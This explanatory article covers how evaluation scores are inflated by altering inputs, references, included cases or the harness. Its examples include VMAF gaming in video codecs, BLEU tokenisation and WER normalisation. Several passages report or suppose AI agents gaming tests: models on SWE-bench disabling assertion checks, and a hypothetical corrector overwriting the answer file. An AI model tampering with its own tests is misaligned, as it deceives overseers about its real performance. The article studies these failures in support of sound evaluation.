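# Evaluating a system that alters its own test inputs or reference answers

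## What does it mean for a system to alter its own test?

To evaluate how well a system works, an evaluator runs it on a set of inputs, compares its outputs with answers the evaluator takes to be right, and summarises the comparison in a score. Engineers compare video encoders this way, hospitals compare diagnostic tests, weather services compare forecasting models, and AI companies compare software agents (programs built on a language model that can take actions, such as running code). The score is informative because the test is independent of the system. If the system, or software around it, changes the inputs, picks the cases that count or rewrites the answers, the resulting score still looks like a measurement but no longer tracks how well the system works.

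### The parts of an evaluation

A spelling corrector is a simple example. An evaluator collects ten sentences that contain mistakes, asks an editor to correct each one, runs the corrector on the original sentences, and counts how many of its outputs exactly match the editor's versions. The corrector gets six right, so it scores 6/10. This small test has seven parts.

| Part | What it is | In the spelling test |
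|---|---|---|
| Input | What the system receives | Ten sentences with mistakes |
| System under test | The program, model or product whose quality the evaluator wants to measure | The corrector |
| Output | What the system returns | Ten sentences, six of them right |
| Reference | The answer, signal or outcome that the evaluator sets beside the output | The editor's version of each sentence |
| Metric | The rule that turns an output and a reference into a number | 1 for an exact match, 0 otherwise |
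| Inclusion rule | The rule that decides which cases enter the score | All ten sentences count |
| Harness | The software that feeds in the inputs, collects the outputs and runs the metric | A script that reads the answer file and prints the total |

Write f for the corrector, xᵢ for a sentence, rᵢ for the editor's version of it and m for the metric, and let wᵢ be 1 if the sentence counts and 0 if it does not. Then

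score = Σ wᵢ · m(f(xᵢ), rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The system appears in this expression only once, as f, and the whole procedure depends on that. If a rival corrector replaces it, the sentences, the editor's versions, the list of cases that count and the code that adds up the total should all stay the same. Any difference between the two scores then comes from the correctors or from chance.

Taken literally, the assumption is too strict for some tests. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studies τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles retail and airline requests while a second language model plays the customer. Each customer message depends on what the agent has just written, so two agents never receive exactly the same inputs. The comparison is still valid as long as the same rule produces the customer's messages for every agent. Only that rule, not each message, has to be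 independent of the system.

### Validity and reliability

*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a search system's apparent effectiveness, which is the score it earns, from its actual effectiveness, which is the real benefit to its users. An evaluation is valid to the degree that the score supports conclusions about that benefit. The paper describes two gaps. The first is between the system and the evaluation, and developers spend most of their effort closing it by raising scores. The second is between the evaluation and what the evaluator cares about, and it is harder to measure and gets much less attention. Altering the test closes the first gap without improving the system and widens the second, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell this from progress.

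*Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal work on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, to psychology and its attempts to test for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides construct validity into several types. The type called content validity is closely relevant to altered tests because it concerns whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject or only a part that is easy to measure. A spelling test that has lost its hardest sentences has poor content validity, even if every remaining sentence is marked correctly.

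Reliability is a different property, which is whether the evaluation gives stable results when repeated. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking it by running the same evaluation twice on the same data, or by drawing fresh samples and seeing how much the result changes. In one study they cite, judges who saw two near-identical documents for the same search need agreed with themselves only 76–85% of the time. An evaluation must be reliable to be valid, because otherwise its results are partly luck, but reliability is not enough. A corrector that can overwrite the answer file will score 10/10 every time, on any ten sentences, which is more consistent than an honest test would be, so rerunning a suspicious test offers little protection against tampering.

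Software testers study the same question using the test oracle, which is whatever decides between pass and fail. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. It also defines the ground truth, a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer but is available only in the most trivial cases. D(a) means that the real oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) means that the ground truth does. The real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, G(a) ⇒ D(a). In an evaluation, the reference, the metric and the harness together act as the oracle. The definition of soundness is useful here because some alterations make individual verdicts wrong, while others leave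 every verdict correct and distort only the total.

### Four routes to a better score

**Changed inputs.** Suppose that one of the corrector's four failures is the sentence "I beleive the recieved wisdom is rong". The corrector fixes the first two misspellings but misses "rong". Someone then adds a script that changes "rong" to "wrong" before the corrector runs. The corrector now returns a perfect sentence, and the score rises to 7/10. This is called preprocessing, which covers any change to an input or a reference before the step being measured. The sentence is accurately marked correct because it matches the editor's version. But the extra point shouldn't be credited to the corrector unless the script belongs to the product and the target quantity (the exact property that the evaluator set out to estimate) is the quality of the two together.

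**Filtered cases.** The harness can also leave the inputs alone but skip any sentence on which the corrector reports low confidence. In this example, that removes three of the four failures and raises the score to 6/7, or about 86%. The corrector still gets the same six sentences right, so the gain comes entirely from the smaller denominator. With c correct answers among n cases, dropping k failures changes the score from c/n to c/(n − k). A corrector that gets only one of the ten sentences right can reach 100% if the harness discards the other nine. An auditor who checked the verdicts one at a time would find no errors in them.

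Suppose a corrector fails four of ten test sentences. An editor then reviews the references for those four with the corrector's output in view and changes two to match it, which raises the score from 6/10 to 8/10. If the original references were right, the oracle is now unsound because it accepts two sentences that the ground truth would reject. The changes might instead fix reference errors, where the reference differed from the truth it stands for. Even then, the procedure favors the corrector because the editor reviewed only the sentences it had failed. No change could lower its score, and any mistake that the editor and the corrector shared remained in the references.

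References can also depend on the system from the start. Barr and colleagues describe regression testing, in which testers use the previous version of a program as the oracle for the next one. This is a sensible way to check whether an update broke something, but it doesn't show whether the old version was right. A system can also depend on the source of its reference. Thomas and colleagues report that Clarke and Dietz, knowing that a 2024 search evaluation was using a language-model tool called UMBRELA to judge relevance, entered a system that re-ranked its results by UMBRELA's output. Unsurprisingly, it rated well. Nobody had altered the judgements, but UMBRELA determined both the system's final ranking and the judgements used to score it.

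**A reachable harness.** In the last variant, the corrector has permission to write to the answer file. It copies its own outputs over the editor's versions, the metric compares each output with itself, and the script prints 10/10. Barr and colleagues' definition of a stimulus helps in spotting this kind of exposure. It covers anything that can affect the system's behaviour, including database contents, device states and configuration as well as explicit inputs. A running system that can write to any of these can change its own test. Preprocessing, filtering and amended references each change one term of the formula, whereas a system with access to the harness can change any of the terms, or skip the formula and change the printed total.

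The corrector is the same program throughout. A rival that scores 7/10 on the original test without altering it is better than the corrector, but would tie with it after the input change and lose to it after each of the other three changes.

### Who does the altering

In the answer-file example, the system itself makes the change, and real AI agents do this too. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched logs of past evaluations at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to fix bugs in real codebases, they found models that had disabled assertion checks, the lines of a test that make it fail when something is wrong. Successes achieved this way made up at least 0.2% of the logs.

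Developers can alter a system's test without changing the system's code. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare their answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of providers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. This is filtering applied to whole scores rather than sentences. Every score depends partly on luck, so choosing the best of many favors lucky ones. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by roughly 100 points, and experiments on the real site showed an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

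The fault may instead lie in the evaluator's own pipeline, and Chen documents an example from his own work. τ-bench grades an agent partly on the state of a database at the end of the conversation. To determine what the database should contain, the benchmark's reward function resets it and runs the reference solution on it, but never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner scores the episode once and gets the correct result. Chen's harness scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so it read a database that already held the correct answer. An agent that ended the conversation without changing anything would therefore pass the database check.

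Chen then replayed the recorded actions on a clean database. Overall success over 4,320 episodes fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 episodes changing from success to failure and none from failure to success. Each of the four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had ranked first by a margin too small to be meaningful, dropped to third behind two Qwen models. The reference had overwritten the output, the reverse of what happened in the answer-file trick, but the metric again compared a thing with itself. The change in ranking is arguably more serious than the inflated scores, since uniform inflation would have left the order of the agents intact.

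Once a system is in use, its users can also alter its test without anyone acting improperly. Suppose the spelling corrector ships in a popular word processor, and a year later the evaluator gathers new test material from the web. Writers have already removed the mistakes that the corrector catches, so the remaining inputs are harder and its score falls. They have also accepted some of its bad suggestions. If the evaluator treats published text as the reference, those suggestions count as correct and raise the score. The net effect could be a higher or lower score.

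The definition does not depend on whether the system intended to alter its test. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, takes this position even for AI models that exploit loopholes. It holds that whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, while the model's own intentions or understanding are a separate issue. Whatever the model intended, the practical harm is that models that keep to the spirit of the instructions look worse than models that do not.

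### Two neighbouring problems

Training on test data inflates scores by changing the system without altering the test. It needs a different remedy from tampering with the test. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks. Scoring with a protected copy of the evaluation code stopped tampering but left the held-out data available for training, while blocking access to the data still allowed tampering.

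A metric can also be a poor proxy for its target when nobody has altered anything. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which optimised its recommendations for clicks and found that this did not bring the subscriber retention it wanted, even though the clicks were genuine.

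## Why can an encoder raise a video's quality score by changing the picture first?

A video encoder compresses a film to make it small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection, and a decoder on the viewer's device rebuilds the picture (the pair is a codec). Compression discards detail, so anyone choosing between encoders wants to know how much quality each one loses at a given bitrate, the number of bits it uses per second of video. Panels of viewers give the best answer, but they are slow and expensive, so most comparisons use a full-reference metric, which scores the processed video by comparing each frame with the original.

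In this kind of test the original video is both the input and the reference. Nothing stops an encoder's developer from adding a step that sharpens the picture or raises its contrast before compression begins. With a simple metric there would usually be little to gain. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is much older than the metrics discussed below, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For 8-bit video, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, PSNR in decibels (dB) is

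PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

When a metric scores a video only by its error against the original, any change to a perfect copy lowers the score, even if viewers like the change. With Netflix's VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion), however, the changed picture can score higher than the perfect copy.

### Where the extra points come from

For each frame, VMAF computes several simpler measures, mainly visual information fidelity (VIF) and a detail loss metric (DLM), along with the amount of change between neighbouring frames. A regression trained on viewers' ratings then combines them into one score, which the software clips to the range 0 to 100. Li (2020), in the Netflix memo *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains how both VIF and DLM can rise above their values for a perfect copy.

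VIF models the human visual system as a noisy channel and estimates how much information about the original gets through it. Write C for a small patch of the original and D for the same patch after processing. The model describes D as a scaled copy of C plus an unrelated error V:

D = g · C + V

g = cov(C, D) / var(C)

var(V) = var(D) − g · cov(C, D)

The gain g measures how strongly the original's variations appear in the processed patch. With n for the variance of the noise in the visual system, the value for one patch is

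VIF = log₂(1 + g² · var(C) / (var(V) + n)) / log₂(1 + var(C) / n)

VMAF sums the top and bottom of this fraction separately over all patches, then divides, and repeats the calculation at four scales. A perfect copy has g = 1 and no error, so its VIF is 1. Compression smooths away fine detail, which pushes g below 1 and adds error, so VIF falls.

Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives D = 1.5C. Then cov(C, D) = 1.5 · var(C), so g = 1.5. Both var(D) and g · cov(C, D) equal 2.25 · var(C), so var(V) = 0. Under the model, the processed patch has a stronger signal and no error. The top of the fraction becomes log₂(1 + 2.25 · var(C)/n), which is larger than the bottom. For a patch whose variance is ten times the visual noise, VIF is log₂ 23.5 / log₂ 11, or about 1.32.

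DLM gives a similar result by a different calculation. It converts each picture into wavelet coefficients, numbers that measure how much horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail the picture has at each place and scale. It then splits each coefficient T of the processed picture into a restored part R, counted as surviving detail, and a remainder, counted as added impairment. Normally R cannot exceed the original picture's coefficient in size. The exception is contrast enhancement, which DLM detects by comparing the ratio of vertical to horizontal detail in the two pictures. If the ratios, expressed as angles, differ by less than one degree, DLM sets R equal to T. Multiplying a picture by 1.5 leaves the ratio unchanged, so all the added contrast counts as surviving detail and the DLM score rises above 1.

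Moderate sharpening can make a video look better, and a metric meant to predict viewers' ratings should reflect that. But according to Li, VMAF also overpredicts quality when the enhancement is overdone. He tested this on the first frame of Akiyo, a small standard test clip, without compressing it. The original scored 97.4 against itself (VMAF doesn't give a perfect copy exactly 100). A sharpened version scored 112.0, and a version with histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values more evenly over the available range, scored 144.0.

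Li switched off clipping to get these figures. With the default settings, both altered frames would have scored 100, the maximum. Histogram equalisation raised VIF above 1 at all four scales, while sharpening lowered it at every scale, to 0.76 at the finest. Sharpening raised only one of the listed components, DLM, to 1.07, but that was enough to lift the total score by more than 14 points.

Researchers at Moscow State University, which runs a regular comparison of video encoders, had already exploited the effect in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues, 2019). They applied sharpening or histogram equalisation to four full-HD videos, then compressed them with the x264 encoder at 3 megabits per second. An optimisation algorithm searched for settings that would raise VMAF without lowering SSIM (structural similarity), an older metric.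 On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The gain varied with the material, and sharpening did not raise the score of a crowd scene. The team ran no viewer test, so the experiment showed that preprocessing could raise VMAF but not whether it made the picture worse.

### Removing the enhancement gain

Netflix addressed this with a second version of the metric called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", meaning the part of a quality score that comes from sharpening or raising contrast rather than from better compression. NEG removes this gain by capping the two quantities that produce it. In VIF, any g above 1 becomes 1. In DLM, R can no longer exceed the original coefficient, even when the software detects contrast enhancement. Users can set looser caps to keep part of the gain.

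The caps stop enhancement from raising the score, but enhancement can still lower it, because the altered picture differs from the original in ways that both components measure as damage. The sharpened frame drops to 85.3 and the equalised one to 78.7, both well below the untouched original's score.

Li then applied both versions to libaom, an open-source encoder for the AV1 video format. Google had added a `tune=vmaf` mode to libaom that preprocesses the picture to raise VMAF. The table gives his results for the same frame, with the default scores unclipped.

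| Version of the frame | Default VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| libaom, ordinary mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| libaom, VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

VMAF tuning scores almost ten points higher on the default model and almost six points lower under NEG. Its default-model score also exceeds the original's 97.4, which is suspicious for a compressed picture. Both encodes used the same quality setting, but their file sizes may differ, and one frame is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence from libaom's developers. With preprocessing, the encoder needed 37.91% less bitrate to reach the same VMAF. When the developers changed only how the encoder allocated its bits, the saving was 4.69%. Most of the apparent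 improvement in compression therefore depended on changing the picture.

Li changed the metric instead of relying on evaluators to turn preprocessing off, because outsiders often can't separate an encoder from its preprocessing, especially when the encoder is proprietary. To check that the caps did no harm in ordinary use, he also tested NEG on two sets of unenhanced videos that viewers had rated. NEG predicted the ratings as well as the default model did, but its scores were typically one to three points lower. The two models' scores are therefore not interchangeable, and a published score means little without the model's name.

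As of the memo's last update in August 2021, Netflix recommends the model `vmaf_v0.6.1neg` for measuring compression alone and the default model, `vmaf_v0.6.1`, for measuring compression and enhancement together. Siniukov and colleagues report the same advice from the developers, who recommend NEG for codec evaluation.

### Attacks on the repaired metric

The same 2021 study tested both models much harder than the 2019 experiment had. It used 618 full-HD videos, including professional footage, user-generated clips and computer graphics. The researchers applied a range of standard picture adjustments to them, using a genetic algorithm to find the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective adjustment was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalisation that works on small regions and limits how far it amplifies contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. An unprocessed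 video already scores close to 100 against itself, so gains of this size are visible only if scores are not capped at 100 (clipped). When the researchers repeated the test with compression, at 2 to 10 megabits per second, VMAF still rose on every video, generally more at high bitrates.

Unlike the earlier study, this one included an online test in which 114 people compared pairs of versions of six videos and chose the one that looked better. The preprocessing had raised VMAF by 46% on average, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of its direct comparisons with a processed version, which the researchers take to mean that most versions were hard to tell apart. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction (a non-linear brightness adjustment) ranked last, while one tone-mapping method, which compresses the range between dark and bright areas, ranked above the original. VMAF therefore rose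 both for a version that people liked more than the original and for the one they liked least, so a rule that all enhancement is cheating would misdescribe the first case.

NEG was much less affected, but sharpening with gamma correction still raised it by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos. Viewers ranked this type of processing last, although the settings that raised NEG the most may have differed from those that viewers saw.

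The VIF formula suggests how NEG can rise despite its caps. If compression weakens the detail in a patch so that g = 0.8 and the error variance is 0.5n, and the original variance is again 10n, VIF is about 0.69. Multiplying the contrast of the decoded patch by 1.25 returns g to exactly 1.0. This also raises the error variance to about 0.78n, but VIF still climbs to 0.79. The cap has no effect because g never exceeds 1. NEG therefore stops a processed picture from outscoring a perfect copy, but a contrast boost can still recover some of the score lost to compression. The test results fit this account. In a later paper, *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) note that sharpening and histogram equalisation could not raise NEG on their own, and that the metric became vulnerable once compression was part of the pipeline.

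That paper also describes a direct attack on VIF. The researchers trained a small neural network to alter photographs before JPEG compression so that a chosen metric would rise, and for VIF the gain reached 98%. They then showed 531 volunteers pairs of compressed photographs, one altered and one not. VIF was higher for the altered photograph in 76.3% of cases, but people chose it in only 1.3%. VIF's ranking was close to the reverse of human judgement, a far worse result than in the 2021 test, where the pictures were hard to distinguish. The method probably explains the difference, since a trained network can find distortions that no off-the-shelf filter would produce.

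Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, further trained three neural-network image codecs to optimize NEG itself. Such a codec learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that combines file size with picture distortion. The researchers used NEG as the only measure of distortion and trained either the encoder or the decoder while holding the other fixed. They tested both options because a content provider might want to update its encoder, and a device maker could ship a new decoder as a software update.

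With the Cheng2020 codec, tuning the decoder raised NEG from 79.8 to 85.1 on a standard set of photographs. PSNR fell from 31.6 dB to 13.9 dB, which means the typical pixel error grew from about 7 levels out of 255 to about 52. The sample pictures had horizontal lines and ringing, a ripple around edges. With the other two codecs, NEG rose by about three points while PSNR fell to 20.9 and 13.6 dB. Their decoders produced a visible checkerboard pattern. Tuning the encoder did less damage. For Cheng2020, it raised NEG to 82.8 and lowered PSNR to 29.2 dB.

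A tuned decoder alters the picture after compression, whereas the earlier attacks mostly altered it before. The metric compares only the original and final frames, so its score doesn't show where in the chain a change was made. Fingscheidt and colleagues did find that NEG could be useful in training when combined with other measures. For one codec's decoder, a loss weighted 80% to squared error and 10% each to NEG and a variant of SSIM raised NEG from 87.4 to 88.0, while PSNR barely changed (35.28 to 35.27 dB). The researchers judged the pictures by eye and ran no formal viewer test, but a PSNR of 13.9 dB leaves little doubt about the damage.

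### NEG's good record with viewers

The reason for training on NEG was its strong agreement with human ratings. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, studied JPEG AI, a new image standard based on neural networks. They compressed five source images at ten bitrates each and collected 96,200 responses from 459 people online. In each trial, a participant saw two compressed versions beside the original and picked the more distorted one. For most trials, the researchers enlarged the images, doubled the compression errors and made each version flicker against the original so that people could see very small differences.

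They compared 15 metrics with the resulting quality scale, using correlations in which 1 means perfect agreement. On the JPEG AI images, NEG did best, with 0.958 for agreement along a fitted curve and 0.963 for agreement in rank order. The default VMAF model scored 0.855 and 0.899. Across 300 images from JPEG AI and five conventional codecs, the CVVDP metric came first, and NEG's rank correlation was still higher than the default model's by a statistically significant margin. Most of the metrics, including CVVDP, overestimated the visible quality of JPEG AI images.

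This result is not a general endorsement of NEG, since the 50 JPEG AI images came from only five sources. In Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Mislead*, the video consultant Jan Ozer points out that Netflix never designed NEG for neural codecs. He argues that it may have succeeded only because its caps happen to suppress the artefacts JPEG AI produces. His explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

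NEG can correlate well with viewers' ratings and still give high scores to ruined pictures, because the two findings come from different kinds of pictures. Jenadeleh and colleagues measured the correlation on pictures that standard codecs produce at various bitrates. Fingscheidt and colleagues used training to search for pictures that score high on NEG, and arrived at images that no ordinary codec would output. A correlation measured on the first kind of picture doesn't show that NEG is reliable on the second. Someone choosing a metric can therefore give NEG's agreement with viewers considerable weight when the competing encoders have not been optimised for NEG, but much less when they have.

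### Scoring against a cleaned copy

VMAF's weakness is in its formulas, but an encoder can gain an undeserved advantage even under PSNR if the evaluator uses the wrong reference. Suppose a source video contains random camera noise with a variance of 25, or a typical error of 5 brightness levels. An encoder removes all the noise first, which makes the video much easier to compress. Compression then adds an error with a variance of 5. Assume the noise and the compression error are independent, so their variances add.

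Against the source, the decoded video differs by both the missing noise and the coding error. The MSE is 25 + 5 = 30, and

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 30) ≈ 33.4 dB

Against the denoised copy, only the coding error remains:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 5) ≈ 41.1 dB

The decoded video is identical in both calculations. Swapping the reference has added 7.8 dB.

The swap can happen through carelessness. If a pipeline denoises the video and then encodes it, a harness that compares the encoder's output with its input will use the denoised copy as the reference, even if nobody chose it. A rival encoder that keeps the noise and reproduces the source with an MSE of 20 would score 35.1 dB. The choice of reference then decides which encoder wins, because the denoising pipeline scores 33.4 dB against the source and 41.1 dB against the denoised copy.

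The denoised copy is a sensible reference for measuring what the compression step alone does to its input. Encoders can be compared fairly this way if they all receive the same denoised video, but not if each supplies its own, because the score then leaves out any damage done by denoising. Suppose the filter also removes fine texture, such as skin or grass, with a variance of 10. Against the source, the MSE rises to 40 and PSNR falls to 32.1 dB, but against the denoised copy PSNR stays at 41.1 dB. A stronger filter would probably raise that second score, because a smoother picture is easier to compress accurately. At the extreme, an encoder that turned every frame plain grey before compressing it could reproduce the grey frames almost perfectly.

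However, scoring against the source, as in the 33.4 dB result, counts all missing noise as damage, and viewers may not mind losing it. Siniukov and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which blurring a video lowered its PSNR but improved viewers' ratings.

### When a good picture scores badly

This conflict is sharper with film grain, the fine random texture that silver crystals leave on photographic film. Many directors consider grain part of the look of their work, and some productions shot on digital cameras add it afterwards. Because grain is random and changes with every frame, an encoder cannot predict it and needs many bits to preserve it.

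*Film Grain Synthesis for AV1 Video Codec* (Norkin and Birkbeck, 2018) describes a way around this. The encoder removes the grain, measures its pattern and strength in flat areas of the picture, and compresses the clean video. It sends the video with a description of the grain that takes up at most 145 bytes. The decoder uses the description to generate a 64 × 64 pixel template of artificial grain, in which each value depends on its neighbours plus fresh random noise. It then covers the picture with blocks cut from random positions in the template, adjusting the grain's strength to the brightness underneath.

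The result can have the right texture even if no grain is where it was in the source, but the mismatch lowers PSNR. To extend the earlier example, suppose the source's grain and the artificial grain each have a variance of 25, and the coding error is still 5. If all three are independent, the MSE is 25 + 25 + 5 = 55 and PSNR is 30.7 dB. Leaving the grain out would give 33.4 dB. An engineer who chose the version with the higher PSNR would therefore deliver the film without grain, which a director would object to.

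Norkin and Birkbeck recognised this and compared the pictures informally by eye rather than relying on objective metrics. In one high-resolution clip, ordinary AV1 compression used 22,137 kilobits per second, while the version with synthesised grain used 5,833 and, in their judgement, preserved the grain better. Overall, they estimated smaller bitrate savings, of up to 50% on video with heavy grain.

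A more careful viewer study, *A Subjective Study of Film Grain Synthesis* by Sapra, Zeng and Yeganeh, is less favorable to film grain synthesis but confirms that metrics cannot judge it. Twenty people with expertise in video quality rated how closely the grain in 273 test sequences resembled the grain in the source, and none of the metrics tested, including VMAF, predicted their ratings well. A full-reference metric compares the two videos position by position. The paper's explanation is that people notice if a structure such as an edge is out of place, but judge grain by its overall statistical character and ignore the position of individual grains.

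The experts, however, generally gave AV1's fully automatic process the lowest ratings of the four compared, complaining of repeating patterns in the grain and blur from the denoising. (The study's authors worked for SSIMWAVE, some participants came from IMAX, and two of the rival processes used an IMAX denoiser, so an independent repeat would be useful.) A low PSNR or VMAF score on a video with synthesised grain could therefore mean either that the grain is convincing but placed differently from the original, or that the denoiser erased real detail.

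Netflix has still deployed film grain synthesis on a large scale. IBC, a trade outlet for broadcasters, reports from Netflix's 2025 account of the rollout that the company tested about 300 titles with varying amounts of grain. Synthesis cut the average bitrate by 36% at resolutions of 1080p and above, but by only 10% at lower resolutions, probably because shrinking the picture already filters out much of the noise. TV Technology's *Netflix Rolls Out AV1 Film Grain Synthesis Streams for Film Content* also reports fewer playback errors and 10% fewer interruptions while the video reloaded in a controlled test on viewers' streams. These improvements benefit viewers, but they come from sending less data and would have appeared even if the grain had looked wrong.

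Judging the picture still takes separate work. According to 8K Association's *Netflix Explains and Develops FGS* (2025), which covers a talk by Netflix's Li-Heng Chen, some random starting values produce visible "caterpillar" artefacts in the grain, and overly strong denoising destroys detail that synthesis cannot restore. Chen advised removing only a thin layer of noise. If denoising gives a strange result at any resolution, Netflix switches off both denoising and synthesis for that part of the film at every resolution, because a viewer's stream may change resolution mid-scene.

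## How much does a score move when the reference is processed before scoring?

Scoring an encoder against a denoised copy of a video can raise its score by several decibels without changing any decoded frames. Researchers in other fields also process references before scoring, often so routinely that they don't report it. Experiments in machine translation, speech recognition and medical imaging show how much this can change a score.

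### One translation, several BLEU scores

BLEU, introduced in 2002 and for many years the dominant metric in machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in a system's output also appear in a human translation. Let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that match the reference, counted over the whole test set. Then

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference and falls below 1 if it is.

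Software has to split text into words before it can count matches. This step is called tokenisation, and how it is done affects the score. Suppose a translation ends in "a frog." and the reference ends in "a newt." If the full stop stays attached to the last word, one word in two matches. If the tokeniser splits it off, the full stop counts as a separate word and two in three match, even though the translation is just as wrong.

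*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) distinguishes between user-supplied and metric-supplied processing of the reference. With user-supplied processing, researchers prepare the reference themselves before passing it to the scoring tool. With metric-supplied processing, the tool prepares the references and outputs in the same way for every system. Scores are comparable only if the references were processed the same way, which user-supplied processing cannot guarantee.

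To measure the effect, Post took the translations that the system online-B produced for the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems each year. He scored them in 12 language directions, processing the outputs and references together in several ways. The table shows three of those directions.

| Processing | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
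|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokeniser, run by the user | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compounds such as "rich-text" split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| WMT's metric-supplied tokenisation | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard tokeniser, with rare words masked | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |

Excluding masking, the German-to-English score varies by 1.8 points, and the average range over all 12 directions is about 1 point. Post notes that differences of this size exceed many of the improvements papers report for new methods. A reader cannot correct for them by adding a constant, because WMT's tokenisation raises the German-to-English score but lowers the English-to-Russian one. Ignoring capital letters also raises the German-to-English score, from 33.0 to 34.2.

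Readers often can't tell which version a paper used. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't determine the exact configuration for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. His own research software once processed the references by mistake, which shifted his scores by half a point.

### Masking rare words

The last row of the table shows a more serious error. Older translation systems had a limited vocabulary, so their developers replaced every rare word in the training text with a single symbol, UNK, for "unknown". This is a reasonable way to prepare text for such a system, but running the same script on the references removes the words that are hardest for the system to translate.

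Suppose the reference is "The heron ate a newt" and the system writes "The eagle ate a frog". Three of the five words match, and so does one of the four two-word sequences. None of the longer sequences match, so BLEU for this sentence alone is 0. If all four animal names are rare words, masking turns both sentences into "The UNK ate a UNK". Every word and sequence then matches, and BLEU rises to 100, although the translation still has the wrong animals.

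In Post's test, masking every reference word that appeared at most once in the training text raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. The German-to-English score rose by only 0.2 points. Much of the difference is probably because Finnish builds many forms of each word by adding endings, so more of its word forms are rare. Post presents masked references as a mistake that researchers could easily make, but he doesn't identify a published paper that made it, and his figures don't show how often it happened.

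### Keeping the reference out of the developer's hands

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a scoring program that downloads the standard test sets and gives the researcher only the source sentences to translate. The researcher returns untokenised translations. The program applies WMT's tokenisation to both the translations and the stored references, then prints the score, so the researcher never needs to open the reference file.

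It also prints a short string that records the settings, including the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capitals and the program's version. These settings can affect the score. With a second reference translation, online-B's English-to-Finnish score rises from 22.04 to 25.25 because the output has more chances to match. The 2014 English-to-German test set also exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this.

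The references are still on the researcher's computer, so sacreBLEU protects against accidents better than against deliberate cheating. Post followed the example of research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, where a shared scoring program had kept results comparable for almost thirty years.

By the mid-2020s, WMT no longer centred on BLEU and relied mainly on human judges and on neural metrics such as COMET, which learn from human ratings. Many papers still reported BLEU alongside them. Neural metrics are designed to tokenise the text themselves rather than leave that step to the researcher, but a researcher can still change the score by editing the references beforehand.

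### Speech recognition and the missing vowels

Speech recognition has a similar problem with a different metric. Word error rate (WER) compares a system's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Lower is better, and a system that adds many words can exceed 100%.

Scoring raw text this way counts differences that no listener could hear as errors. If the reference is "Zero tolerance, he said." and the system writes "0 tolerance he said", three of the four words differ and WER is 75%, even though the system recognised every word correctly. Evaluators therefore normalise both transcripts first, rewriting them in a common form. Most use code that OpenAI released with its Whisper speech recogniser. For English, it removes punctuation, capitals and filler words such as "um", standardises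 spelling and turns number words into digits, which reduces the WER in this example to 0%.

Whisper's developers lacked the linguistic knowledge to write such rules for every language, so for most other languages the code simply replaces every character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with a space. This does little harm in European languages, because the code first merges each accent with its letter. But in the scripts of Hindi, Tamil and many other South Asian languages, most vowels after a consonant are marks. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show that the code deletes these vowels and splits words where they stood.

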